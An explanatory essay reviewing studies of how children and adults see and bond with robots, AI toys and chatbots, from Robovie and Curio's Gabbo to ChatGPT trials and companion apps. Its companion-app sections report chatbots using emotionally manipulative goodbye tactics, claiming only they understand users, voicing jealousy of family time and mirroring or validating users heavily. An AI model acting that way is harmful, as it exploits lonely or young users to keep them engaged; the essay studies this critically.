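Children may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the machine thinks and feels. This explanation is close to Piaget's account of animism, and it fits the age trends and some of the children's factual errors. Most of the children who met Robovie, for example, wrongly believed that nobody was controlling it, although the researchers had taken some trouble to deceive them.

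Children's answers also depend on what they think makes the machine move. Chernyak and Gary (2016) found that children aged five and seven attributed more feelings to a robot dog that seemed to act by itself than to one that a person controlled remotely, and showed more moral concern for it. This is consistent with the children reasoning from beliefs about the robot, since a child who is only pretending can give feelings to either dog.

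Experience seems to change children's ideas about robots in more complicated ways than just correcting a childish mistake. Bernstein and Crowley (2008) found that children who knew more about robots were less likely to call one alive but more likely to call it intelligent, in a way unlike people or animals. Scaife and van Duuren (1995) found that five-year-olds said a robot had no brain, while children aged seven and eleven said it had one, though not the same as a human brain. Cohn and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between children and adults in how many thought Alexa was like a real person. Roughly 30% to 40% of each group thought so.

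The decline with age may also be partly due to how the machines respond. A six-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that Alexa cannot get upset, because when the child tried to upset it, it said only that it was not sure about that. Older children have had more time to see such failures. A machine running on a large language model would answer fluently, so children may not outgrow their belief in its feelings at the same rate.

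Festerling and Siraj reject the assumption behind both explanations. Saying that a child behaves "as if" Alexa were a friend assumes that everyone already knows what a friend is, and that the child is either playing at friendship or wrong about it. They argue that people learn what is human by experience, and that today's children are learning it among machines that combine human and non-human qualities. In an earlier study, *Alexa, what are you?* (2020), they talked with 27 children aged six to ten. Many were neither playing nor confused when they described Alexa in terms of computer chips and hard disks. The same is true of those who reasoned, rightly or not, that a machine can never be cleverer than its maker because people have to put their own intelligence into it.

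Festerling and Siraj are right that a fixed adult standard can make a thoughtful answer look like an error. But their argument does not rule out that children are sometimes mistaken, because whether Alexa feels pain does not depend on how a child has learned to use the word "friend".

### Neither alive nor not alive

When Kahn and colleagues asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not choose. One child called the robot "half living, half not". After the AIBO study, Kahn had proposed that such machines might belong to a new category. He compared asking whether they are living to showing people something orange and asking whether it is red or yellow.

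Severson and Carlson set out five kinds of evidence that this hypothesis would need:

- **Mixed attributions.** Children should give machines some qualities of living things and not others. They do. Jipson and Gelman (2007) found that four- and five-year-olds rarely gave a robot dog biological properties but did give it perception and psychological abilities.
- **Sincerity.** The attributions should not be pretence. Severson's questions and Sweezy's prizes support this, with the doubts already described.
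- **Likeness in function.** Children should see the machine as doing what a person does by different means, as those who gave the robot a different sort of brain seem to have done.
- **Persistence.** The beliefs should survive growing up. The evidence is divided. Flanagan and colleagues found a steady decline, while more than half of Kahn's 15-year-olds still gave Robovie a mind and some moral standing.
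- **A generational shift.** Children who grow up with better machines should be more inclined to see them as a kind of their own. Nobody can establish this from children tested at a single time.

Children who won't call a machine either "living" or "not living" may also just be unsure, as someone can be unsure whether a sponge is an animal or a plant without thinking it is a third kind of thing. Flanagan and colleagues' results raise a different problem for the idea of a new category, because children did not think of the three machines in the same way. They linked Alexa's feelings to its thinking, but Roomba's to its bodily experiences. If children have one new category, it is a loose one, and they may instead be working out what each machine can do from what they have seen it do.

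### An experiment that could decide

An experiment could separate the three explanations by having the same children meet a robot, a stuffed dog and a living dog. The robot would tell half of the children that it has feelings and never mention feelings to the rest, so that the researchers could measure how much its claims matter.

| If children are | An adult outside the game asks, and the answer costs something | They see how the robot works | They learn a new fact about one robot |
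|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | They credit the robot with less | Little changes | They do not extend it in any regular way |
| Mistaken | Little changes | They credit the robot with less | They extend it to people and animals |
| Using a new category | Little changes | They deny that it is alive but still credit it with a mind | They extend it to other robots only |

Children can easily say that a robot should stay out of the closet, so a stronger test would have them give something up to keep it out. They might have to hand over some of the stickers they had earned, much as the child in the sock experiment had to hand an adult a box that would be of real use. To show children how the robot works, the researchers could let them type its lines and hear it say that it was scared, and then that it was not. Kahn and colleagues told the children the truth about Robovie only at the end, and they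 report no answers given afterward.

A standard way to find out which things children group together is to teach them a new fact about one thing and see which others they apply it to. If children learn that one bird has a certain substance inside it, they expect other birds to have it too. A child with a real category for robots should likewise extend a fact about one robot to other robots, but not to a stuffed dog.

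The result might well differ by age. Three-year-olds may be mistaken about machines that ten-year-olds put in a separate category. Kahn and colleagues had no adults in their study, and they suggested that teenagers might be the most sceptical group. The children who met Robovie in 2007 are now about 28 to 34, and researchers could ask them the same questions again.

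## Young children with talking toys and chatbots

Robovie could hold a conversation only because a hidden operator chose its words. The talking doll Hello Barbie needed no operator, but its replies were limited to a set of more than 8,000 recorded lines, according to *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026). An AI toy composes a new reply each time, so even its manufacturer doesn't know exactly what it will say.

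Studies of young children with talking toys and chatbots are recent and small. The main ones included between 8 and 76 children, and in most, researchers observed the children for only one or two sessions. Children hugged the toys, asked them questions and got impatient when the toys misunderstood them. They thought a chatbot had considerable mental abilities, though not as great as a parent's. When six- and eight-year-olds could ask either ChatGPT or their own parent why people behave as they do, they asked ChatGPT more often.

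### How a toy answers "I love you"

In March 2026 Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge published the first report of the AI in the Early Years project. They had filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio, and then interviewed each child and a parent. The project focused on children up to five from disadvantaged areas. It was the first systematic study of how such toys influence development at that age, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge AI centre that Gibson co-directs. But filming a play session records how children behave with a toy and does not measure how the toy affects their development.

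The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. Goodacre acknowledges that this may only reflect vivid imaginations. Children in the AIBO study showed about as much affection to a silent stuffed dog as to the robot, so hugs are weak evidence that talking makes a toy more loved. One early-years practitioner worried that children "think" the toy "loves them back" when it doesn't.

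Gabbo's replies did little to encourage that belief. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." This sounds like a warning to adults who misuse a chatbot, so a safety rule probably flagged the remark as improper. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, described itself as "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. The researchers note that this may have given the child the impression that the sadness was unimportant. When another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject.

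Better speech recognition would have caught "I'm sad", and a better filter would have let "I love you" through. Gabbo's answer about the present is harder to fix because it was true. To accept the present, Gabbo would have to pretend to have hands. Even two-year-olds can join in this kind of pretending. But a toy that pretends freely may also say that it loves the child, and a three-year-old may not know what is pretend and what is real.

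Goodacre worries that children will tell a toy about feelings they might otherwise have shared with an adult, and so get comfort from neither. Unlike a blanket, a talking toy can also interrupt a child who is calming down.

The toy also sometimes ignored interruptions or mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. The study covered 14 children and one toy, so it shows that such failures happen but gives little idea of how common they are. Some practitioners in the project still thought that these toys could eventually help children with language.

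### From curiosity to hostility

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025 with eight older children, aged 6 to 11. The children played in small groups with Gabbo, Grem or Grok, toys from the same company. They also finished comic strips that broke off at an awkward moment, for instance after a toy had repeated a secret in front of the family.

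They began by asking the toy's name, birthday and favourite things, much as they might with a new classmate. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, the three children in the group squealed, and one of them hugged it. A girl was disappointed that another toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

Then the toys failed to do what the children expected. A boy tickled a toy's toes and nothing happened. The phrase for switching a toy off was "go to sleep". When the same boy tried "Go to bed" and other variations, it kept talking, and he said afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, a toy sometimes told them to use the company's mobile app, which two boys called advertising. A girl who wanted a story got either silence or a question about what she would like to do today, and concluded, "Yeah,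 this thing does not work."

The children tried hard to repair these conversations before they lost patience. They repeated themselves, spoke louder and held the toy closer, and one girl banged on its head and told it to wake up. Two boys said, "Stop. You're arrested." When that failed, they let the toy lead and asked it for jokes, which worked briefly. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that children eventually called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

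Children also treat ordinary toys roughly, as they did the stuffed dog in the AIBO study. The Washington children, though, were angry specifically because the toys seemed clever enough to understand them and then didn't. Dangol and colleagues see some of the hostility as children testing the toys' limits, which they also did by setting them harder and harder sums.

Children might behave differently at home. These eight belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group that helps researchers design technology, and the adults asked them what they disliked as well as what they liked. Other children were watching, which may have encouraged the insults. Some of the faults may be specific to Curio's toys. Two boys said Alexa interrupts less and responds faster, and one of them thought Alexa in a stuffed toy would be fine.

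In 12 of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children explained a chatbot's failures in human terms. They said a silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or dead, and one that could not answer was stupid or not listening. Some children helped it by using simpler words, as they might with a person who had not understood, while others rejected it. But such explanations may be only a convenient way of talking. Adults say that a computer is asleep, and Curio chose "go to sleep" as a command, so a child who shakes the toy and asks "Are you awake now?" may just be using the manufacturer's terms.

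### How much of a mind

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, asked 23 American children aged five and six what a chatbot could do, and asked the same about a parent. The chatbot was Fluffo, an animated red panda on a screen, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Each child drew a picture with a parent and then told a story about it in three sessions of up to ten minutes: with Fluffo, with the parent, and finally with both. Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions in groups of five. The average number of yes answers in each group was:

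| Five questions about whether it can | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive, such as see or hear | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feel emotions, such as happiness or sadness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagine, such as pretend or joke | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Know things, such as understand or learn | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Fluffo's highest scores were for abilities that it did have in some sense. It took in the children's speech and worked their ideas into the story, so children had some reason to say that it could hear or learn. The score for emotions is more surprising, but the study had no silent toy panda for comparison. Children in the AIBO study attributed mental states even to a stuffed dog, so some of Fluffo's score may be unrelated to its conversation.

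Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, eight chose the one with Fluffo alone, four the one with the parent alone and seven the one with both. Fluffo, a talking panda, may have appealed partly because it was new to them, since only two of the 23 children had used a chatbot before. When asked about a future story, half of 20 children wanted Fluffo and the parent together. This fits Goodacre and Gibson's advice that parents join in the play and talk with the child about what the toy says.

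The children also wore a cap that shone near-infrared light into the head to measure oxygen in the blood, a sign of which parts of the brain are active. Recordings from 18 children were usable. The researchers looked at the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region people use to work out what others know or intend. The more a child thought Fluffo could perceive, the more active this region tended to be when the child was alone with it (a correlation of 0.68), and the less active it tended to be when the parent joined in (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that children who thought Fluffo could perceive more were trying harder to guess what it had in mind, and that a parent made this easier by explaining what was going on.

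These two correlations are less independent than they look. The researchers measured activity in each session against the child's own average across all three, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below it in another. The session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo tended to say they felt more scared, but they rated their mood only once, at the end. The average rating for fear was 1.27 on a scale that started at 1, so very few can have been frightened.

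Such children may know that the chatbot is a machine and still treat it as a friend. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and found it in 8 of their 35 studies. Their example is a child who says a chatbot is "programmed by humans" but still asks about its favourite colour or whether it is happy. They describe the two understandings as contradictory, but a child can ask a teddy bear its favourite colour without believing it has one. Airenti's argument that people address things socially whatever they believe about them applies here too. Children who said that a chatbot was made by people and yet could think for itself are better evidence of a double view, because they were stating what they thought it was.

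Jayathilake and Ma conclude, on weak evidence, that children under about seven largely lack this protective knowledge. Only a fifth of the studies they reviewed included children that young, and they still found two of their four forms of dual consciousness in this age group. When a study covered several age groups, they counted its findings for all of them, so their tally doesn't separate what younger and older children thought.

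### Whom children ask about other people

Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University, with Katja Kallin and Adam Ström, had 70 children choose between a parent and a chatbot to answer each of 21 questions. Half the children were six and half were eight. They could reach the parent, who was in another room, through a smartphone, and ChatGPT's voice mode through an iPad. Only the one they chose answered, and neither the parent nor the chatbot was informed when the child chose the other. The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' blog article *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail.

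A third of the questions were about facts, a third about the child's own life and a third about other people, such as what it means if somebody looks at you a lot without saying anything. The researchers scored the choices from −7 for always the parent to +7 for always ChatGPT. This works out as the following average numbers of questions, out of seven, that went to ChatGPT:

| Questions about | Age 6 | Age 8 |
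|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as how far it is to the moon | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people's behaviour | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life, such as a first word | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Earlier research with voice assistants had also found that children ask machines for facts and people for personal information. The new finding is that children treated questions about other people like factual questions, such as those about the moon. The researchers had made no prediction about the questions about other people, because they thought children might see people as better judges of feelings or might expect such questions to have a correct answer.

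About half of the children (51%) said that ChatGPT knew the most, and 23% said their parents did. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." But 82% said that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Another child, aged six, said, "Yes, he just lied," which attributes intent to ChatGPT as well as error.

That remark suggests a limit to the result. The questions about other people concerned an unnamed person, so a parent's knowledge of the child's classmates did not help. If the question had been why a particular friend had gone quiet, more children might have picked up the phone. The researchers had also told ChatGPT the children's names and interests and let them chat with it for about five minutes beforehand, and some may have wanted to hear more from it. The researchers did not ask the children for their reasons. All the children lived in one Swedish university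 city.

Children who prefer to ask a machine do not necessarily trust it more than a person. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) found that 30 children aged five and six preferred to ask an Amazon Echo speaker about obscure animals, but did not trust the speaker more when it and a person contradicted each other.

The Uppsala researchers suggest that children who often ask AI about other people might also learn from it the words and ideas they use to think about people, though their experiment did not test this. A question about why somebody is staring rarely has one answer. A parent can ask what happened at school that day, but the researchers had told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions. This does not show whom children turn to when they are frightened, which is what would matter for attachment.

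### Is a chatbot a new kind of imaginary friend?

A parent who has read that many children have imaginary companions, and that most of these children are fine, might be tempted to think the same about chatbots. The argument would be:

1. An imaginary companion is a friend who is not a real person, and the child knows this.
2. Imaginary companions do most children no harm.
3. A chatbot friend is not a real person either, and the child knows this too.
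4. So chatbot friends will do most children no harm.

The evidence on imaginary companions supports the first two premises, but the claim that children know what a chatbot is holds only in part. Children don't make up a chatbot as they do an imaginary companion, so they have to learn what it is from adults or from the chatbot's mistakes. Kim's five- and six-year-olds said yes to most questions about Fluffo's emotions.

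Even if every child knew exactly what a chatbot was, the conclusion would follow only if this knowledge is what makes imaginary friends harmless. They may instead be harmless because the child invents everything they say or can drop them at will. The four questions that separate a teddy bear from an AI toy help to check these explanations.

Children make up what their imaginary friends say, whereas a language model generates what a chatbot says. This difference would shrink if children could write the chatbot's character themselves. Xiao and colleagues let 76 children aged seven to nine do this in a two-week summer-school workshop. Each child chose a familiar toy, described its job, personality and rules, and then talked with a chatbot version of it on a school computer. The characters resembled the companions that children invent. Of 71 children, 48 wanted a warm personality, such as kind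 or happy, and 41 ruled out rudeness, such as bad words or bullying.

Although the children wrote the toy's character, they did not control what it said. About 61% of their messages tested the toy, mostly on who it was, what it knew and what it could do. When its replies differed from what they had in mind, they usually corrected it or asked again, and few changed its settings. Their lessons encouraged such testing, and for part of the workshop the software inserted factual errors for them to find. Even so, a child does not need to ask an imaginary friend who it is, and in this respect an AI toy is closer to Robovie, with a language model in place of the hidden operator.

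Because a chatbot's words don't come from the child's imagination, they can also tell the child something new. When a child asks for help with school work, the chatbot may give the right answer, which makes it more useful than an imaginary companion, but it may also give a wrong answer just as confidently.

Children with imaginary companions tend to think more about other minds, possibly because they invent both sides of a conversation. If so, a chatbot that supplies one side should give children less practice. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary*, a researcher reports that children talk more with people than with AI, and are more likely to steer the conversation by adding their own thoughts or asking further questions. With an imaginary friend, the child does all the steering. However, imaginary companions may not be what causes children to think more about other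 minds, in which case using a chatbot instead may not take that benefit away.

A chatbot responds to the child, whereas an imaginary friend responds only in the child's imagination. The four-year-olds in Gleason's study described real and imaginary friends in similar terms, which suggests that children don't need a spoken reply to get what they get from a friend. A chatbot might just add a voice to something they already do. But a chatbot, unlike an imaginary friend, can mishear a child who says "I'm sad" or fail to play along when offered an imaginary present.

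Talking toys and imaginary companions seem most alike in how hard they can be to control. Imaginary companions can be as disobedient as the Curio toys that kept talking when children wanted them to stop. But the child makes up the companion's disobedience, whereas someone else decides that a toy should send children to the company's app. Parents may also want a say in how a chatbot talks with their child, which they don't have with an invisible friend. The interviewers for *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) planned to ask parents whether a chatbot should allow open-ended conversation or return the child to a scenario that the parent had approved.

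Parents may know little about their children's imaginary companions or chatbots. Only half of the mothers in Davis and colleagues' study confirmed the imaginary companion their child described. Before a University of Oulu workshop with children aged 10 to 12, only one parent thought their child had any experience of AI, although the children were using it regularly and some spoke of AI girlfriends and boyfriends. Parents unaware of an imaginary companion miss some of their child's own ideas, but with a chatbot they miss what a company's product has been telling the child.

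A child can end an imaginary friendship by losing interest in it, but the boy who told his toy to go to bed could not end even one conversation with it until an adult helped him with the right words.

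## What human-like chatbots do to teenagers and adults

Teenagers and adults can switch a chatbot off without help, and most of them know far more than a five-year-old about what it is. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), Sara Megan Kay, who calls an AI character named Jack her husband, says that people who choose AI for company know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." But her case shows that this knowledge does not prevent a bond. So the more useful question about older users is whether regular conversation with a chatbot changes how lonely they are and whom they turn to.

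### From trying a chatbot to relying on one

In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children and media, reported that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions. In 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, put the figure for children aged 10 to 17 at 8%. Most of this gap comes from what each survey counted as a companion.

In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) reported survey results from 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" (Axios, *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, 2025), which covered apps such as Character.AI and Replika but also ChatGPT and Claude. Robb wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary use of ChatGPT (Education Week, 2025). About half of the teenagers used companions regularly (Common Sense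 Media, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 2025), and about a third used them for social or relational purposes (eMarketer, *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes*, 2025). The last figure is the closest to what most people would mean by using a chatbot for company.

Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, counted only apps that companies market as friends, partners or emotional support. They surveyed 1,950 Australian children in February and March 2026 and asked separately what the children did with ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT. Half of those who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social. However, this category included asking for advice about physical health, so a question about a sore knee counted. Converting the results into shares of all the children surveyed shows how quickly the numbers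 fall as the questions get closer to reliance:

| What the child reported | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Ever used an AI assistant or companion | 79% |
| Ever used one for any personal or social purpose | 43% |
| Ever chatted with one about feelings or challenges | 17% |
| Uses one at least daily, for any purpose | 16% |
| Ever "hung out" or chatted with one, a bit like a friend | 13% |
| Ever used one for company or to feel less lonely | 4% |
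| Used a companion app in the past four weeks | 4% |

Even the 4% who wanted company may have tried it only once, because the question asked for reasons the child had *ever* had. The table doesn't measure emotional dependence. The survey recruited children through their parents, from an online panel, and some children may have hidden their use of companion apps. Only 43% of parents whose child had used one knew about it.

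The wording of a question can also inflate a figure. Sony AI cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which nearly one in five American high school students said that they *or someone they know* had had a romantic relationship with AI. A whole group of friends could say yes because one of them had an AI girlfriend. When Herbert and colleagues asked Australian teenagers about themselves, 7% of those who had used an assistant or companion said they had flirted with it, been romantic with it or dated it.

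Personal use usually develops gradually. Among children who had talked with ChatGPT about personal things, 9% had done so from the start, 34% after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times. This fits the argument of Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) that emotional support from AI mostly arises by accident during ordinary use, rather than because lonely people seek a companion.

Some groups use companion apps more than others. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. The figure was 27% among sexually diverse teenagers, of whom the survey included only 96, and 8% among their straight peers. Children who are already struggling may look for someone to talk to, so a link between companion apps and poor mental health could appear even if the apps did no harm.

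### What makes a chatbot seem like someone

Developers decide much of what makes a chatbot seem human, including whether it talks about its feelings, how much it remembers and what it does when a user wants to leave. The evidence that these features change users' behaviour is uneven, and most direct for how chatbots respond to goodbyes.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), many of the apps used one of six emotionally manipulative tactics. These messages made users stay longer and write more, in some cases up to 14 times as much after the goodbye. The longer conversations weren't necessarily welcome, since some people may have replied out of annoyance, or out of politeness, as children did when they let Robovie's mistake about their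 shoes pass.

Children encounter this behaviour too. In the Australian survey, 8% of users said an AI had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, 5% said it had suggested that only it really understood them, and 3% said it had told them it was jealous of time they spent with family or friends. Users can also face this kind of appeal when they delete an account. Neuroscience News quotes a Character.AI warning that the user will lose "the love we shared".

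Such messages work partly because the chatbot talks as if it had feelings. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study of forum posts by Replika users, whose researchers named the app's expressions of intense need as one thing that may encourage dependence. The posts cannot show how often this happens. In an experiment with 981 adults, those who believed that their emotions affected the chatbot ended up slightly more dependent on it, but growing dependence may have led them to believe this.

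Flattery and agreement are harder to study, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user says. An analysis summarised by Stanford SCALE found that companion chatbots mirrored users' emotions from one message to the next, expressed more love and optimism than the users did, and went along with 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages. Among the same 981 adults, those whose feelings the chatbot validated more often were more likely to say afterwards that they would take personal matters to an AI. The odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation of extra validation. But people who share more troubles get more sympathy, and they may also be more likely to come to prefer the chatbot anyway.

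Memory has the weakest evidence behind it, but there is good reason to expect it to matter. A child refuses a copy of a bear largely because of the history shared with the original, which only the child remembers. A chatbot that refers to last month's quarrel supplies part of the shared history itself. *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* (Neuroscience News) reports that Drexel University researchers named memory as one of the things that make these programs harder to leave than earlier technology, but they relied on teenagers' own accounts. A proper test would give half of the users a chatbot that forgets everything after each conversation.

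Replika users tend to praise its constant availability. *Human 2.0?* identifies availability as one of four main themes in interviews with 21 users and in Reddit posts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats it as a danger because a relationship with a companion has no natural endpoint, whereas friends move away and need to sleep. The paper is conceptual and describes its account of causes and harms as speculative.

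### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran the experiment with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person, with equal odds, to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. One group got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, another got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics.

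Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The headline result, that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent, did not come from the random assignment:

| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in which group? | Result after four weeks |
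|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | Voice users slightly less lonely and less dependent |
| Personal or open-ended topics | Yes | Personal group slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| More or less time per day | No | Longer users lonelier, less sociable and more dependent |
| Before or after the 28 days | No, everyone used the chatbot | Slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable |

Participants decided for themselves how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from one minute to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start. This accounts for the possibility that people who were already lonely talked more, but not for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, would probably have become lonelier and also talked more with ChatGPT. The chatbot may have made heavy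 users lonelier, but this trial cannot show that it did. It also cannot show that ChatGPT made people less lonely, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot and the small average fall in loneliness might reflect the season or the holidays.

The comparison between voice and text is sounder, but its results are small. On a four-point loneliness scale, the coefficients for the two voices were −0.03 and −0.04. For dependence, on a five-point scale, they were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for time spent with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot itself affected that time, which rose from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen for the text group, whereas six minutes was typical with the engaging voice, so the adjustment compares rather different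 people and loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

Even with that caveat, the results count against the idea that a more human-sounding machine always creates more dependence. Text conversations contained the most emotional exchanges, and people disclosed more about themselves in them. Fang and colleagues suggest this may be because people can type in private and can imagine whatever voice suits them when they read a reply. If they are right about the imagined voice, a text chatbot resembles Turkle's traditional doll in that the user supplies part of its character.

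We can probably learn little from the trial about the people who worry parents and clinicians most. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had never used a companion app, and after the first week their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Those who had used companion apps before became more dependent during the month. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 644 were left out of the analysis for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little, so the 981 participants analysed were people willing to talk to ChatGPT nearly every day. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with more capable models.

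### Whom people choose next time

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different question about the same 981 people. Before and after the 28 days, participants had said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could say yes to both.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
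|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

This is better evidence of cause than the loneliness results, because Shi and colleagues assigned the topics at random and the non-personal group used the chatbot for a month without talking about their lives. That group's preferences barely changed. The personal group was already keener on AI at the start, but the difference between the groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for this. The share choosing a human fell significantly more in the personal group than in the non-personal one. For open-ended conversation, the fall could be due to chance.

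However, Fang and colleagues found that the personal group was less dependent than the open-ended group, so people can become more willing to take their problems to a chatbot without feeling that they need it. Some of the change may be ordinary learning, as when someone finds a visit to a new doctor useful and says they would go again. The ten-point fall in the share who would choose a human is harder to explain as learning about AI. Nobody checked whether participants actually confided less in their friends, and 72% of the personal group would still have chosen a person.

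Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people had a single five-minute text conversation. Each participant recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to tell an AI or a human stranger about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, and participants knew which they had. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

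The gap between the two groups seems to have opened mostly because people who talked to a human stranger warmed to strangers, rather than because five minutes with a chatbot drew people away from humans. Among those who got an AI, about 68% had wanted one in the first place, and their preference hardly changed. Among those who got a person, about 62% had initially wanted an AI, and after the conversation that fell to 45.5%. They found the listener much less judgmental than they had feared. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, so without a group that talked to nobody, the study cannot show exactly how much each conversation changed people's preferences. But the result looks at least as encouraging about human contact as it does worrying about AI. The 28-day trial had no group that talked to a person every day, so it could not detect a similar effect.

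The experiments also qualify a common claim that AI gives better emotional support than people do. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted an AI to begin with. A computer rated the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen the AI, so the difference lay in how people received them. The human partner was a stranger from an online panel who, like the AI, had been told to be supportive and empathetic, and a sister or an old friend would have been harder for the AI to outdo.

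### Relief from loneliness

Many users of companion apps say that the apps help them. One of the four themes in the interviews and Reddit posts described in *Human 2.0?* was that AI friends reduce loneliness. Early studies cited by the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) also found that some users felt less lonely and were in a better mood. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes students who used chatbots running on GPT-3, an early large language model. Some reported feeling supported and less lonely, and some also worried about privacy and relying on the chatbot too much.

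There is no reason to think these people are wrong about how they feel. Toddlers with a blanket played longer in a strange room, so comfort evidently doesn't have to come from something that understands the person being comforted. But these users may not be typical, and their relief may not last. People who found Replika useless have mostly left the forums where researchers collect posts. Someone who writes to a companion chatbot on a bad evening would often feel better by the next day anyway. A user can also feel less lonely after each conversation but see fewer people over a year, which a questionnaire given right after a conversation would miss.

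Surveys that compare users at a single time have the opposite problem and tend to make the apps look bad. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions to test whether loneliness predicts intimacy with the companion, and how far this depends on the user's age and insecurity in relationships. They treat loneliness as the cause, but acknowledge that a survey of this kind could not rule out that companions make people lonely.

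Longer studies have conflicting results on loneliness. ICT&health's "AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users" reports findings of deeper loneliness but also cites South Korean work from the same year that suggests the opposite. Both could be right if companions help people who have company and harm those who have little, or if how people use them matters more than whether they do. AIBM thinks the risk is concentrated among heavy users, who are often already vulnerable and isolated. To find out, researchers would have to give companions to some lonely people but not others, and follow both groups for much longer than a month.

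### Attachment, addiction or neither

De Freitas argues in a May 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, that attachment theory already explains people's relationships with AI companions. He says users show all four marks of attachment. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they reply, adapt to the user, are always there and carry little risk of rejection, a combination that no person or security blanket can offer. He does not think such attachment is bad in itself. Reliable support can be good for people, and problems arise when the companion becomes unreliable, for instance after an abrupt update or a poor response to a crisis.

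The evidence for the four marks of attachment varies in quality. As evidence that users seek closeness, De Freitas cites a study of 14 Replika users who routinely talked to the app over lunch or before bed. In another study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant rated themselves less close to it than to the people they knew. Affectional bonds that Ainsworth did not count as attachment would also involve this kind of closeness.

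People turn to chatbots for comfort, so the safe haven is plausible, and some are plainly distressed when a company takes a companion away. The secure base is the hardest mark to establish, since people would have to do more in the rest of their lives because the companion is there. Heavier users in the 28-day trial socialised less, which if anything suggests the opposite, but this is only a correlation.

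De Freitas observes that the apps also appear to need care. A user who stays up because the companion would be sad if they left is giving care rather than receiving it, like the children who tucked Gremmy into bed. But with the apps, a company earns money from the time the user spends doing this.

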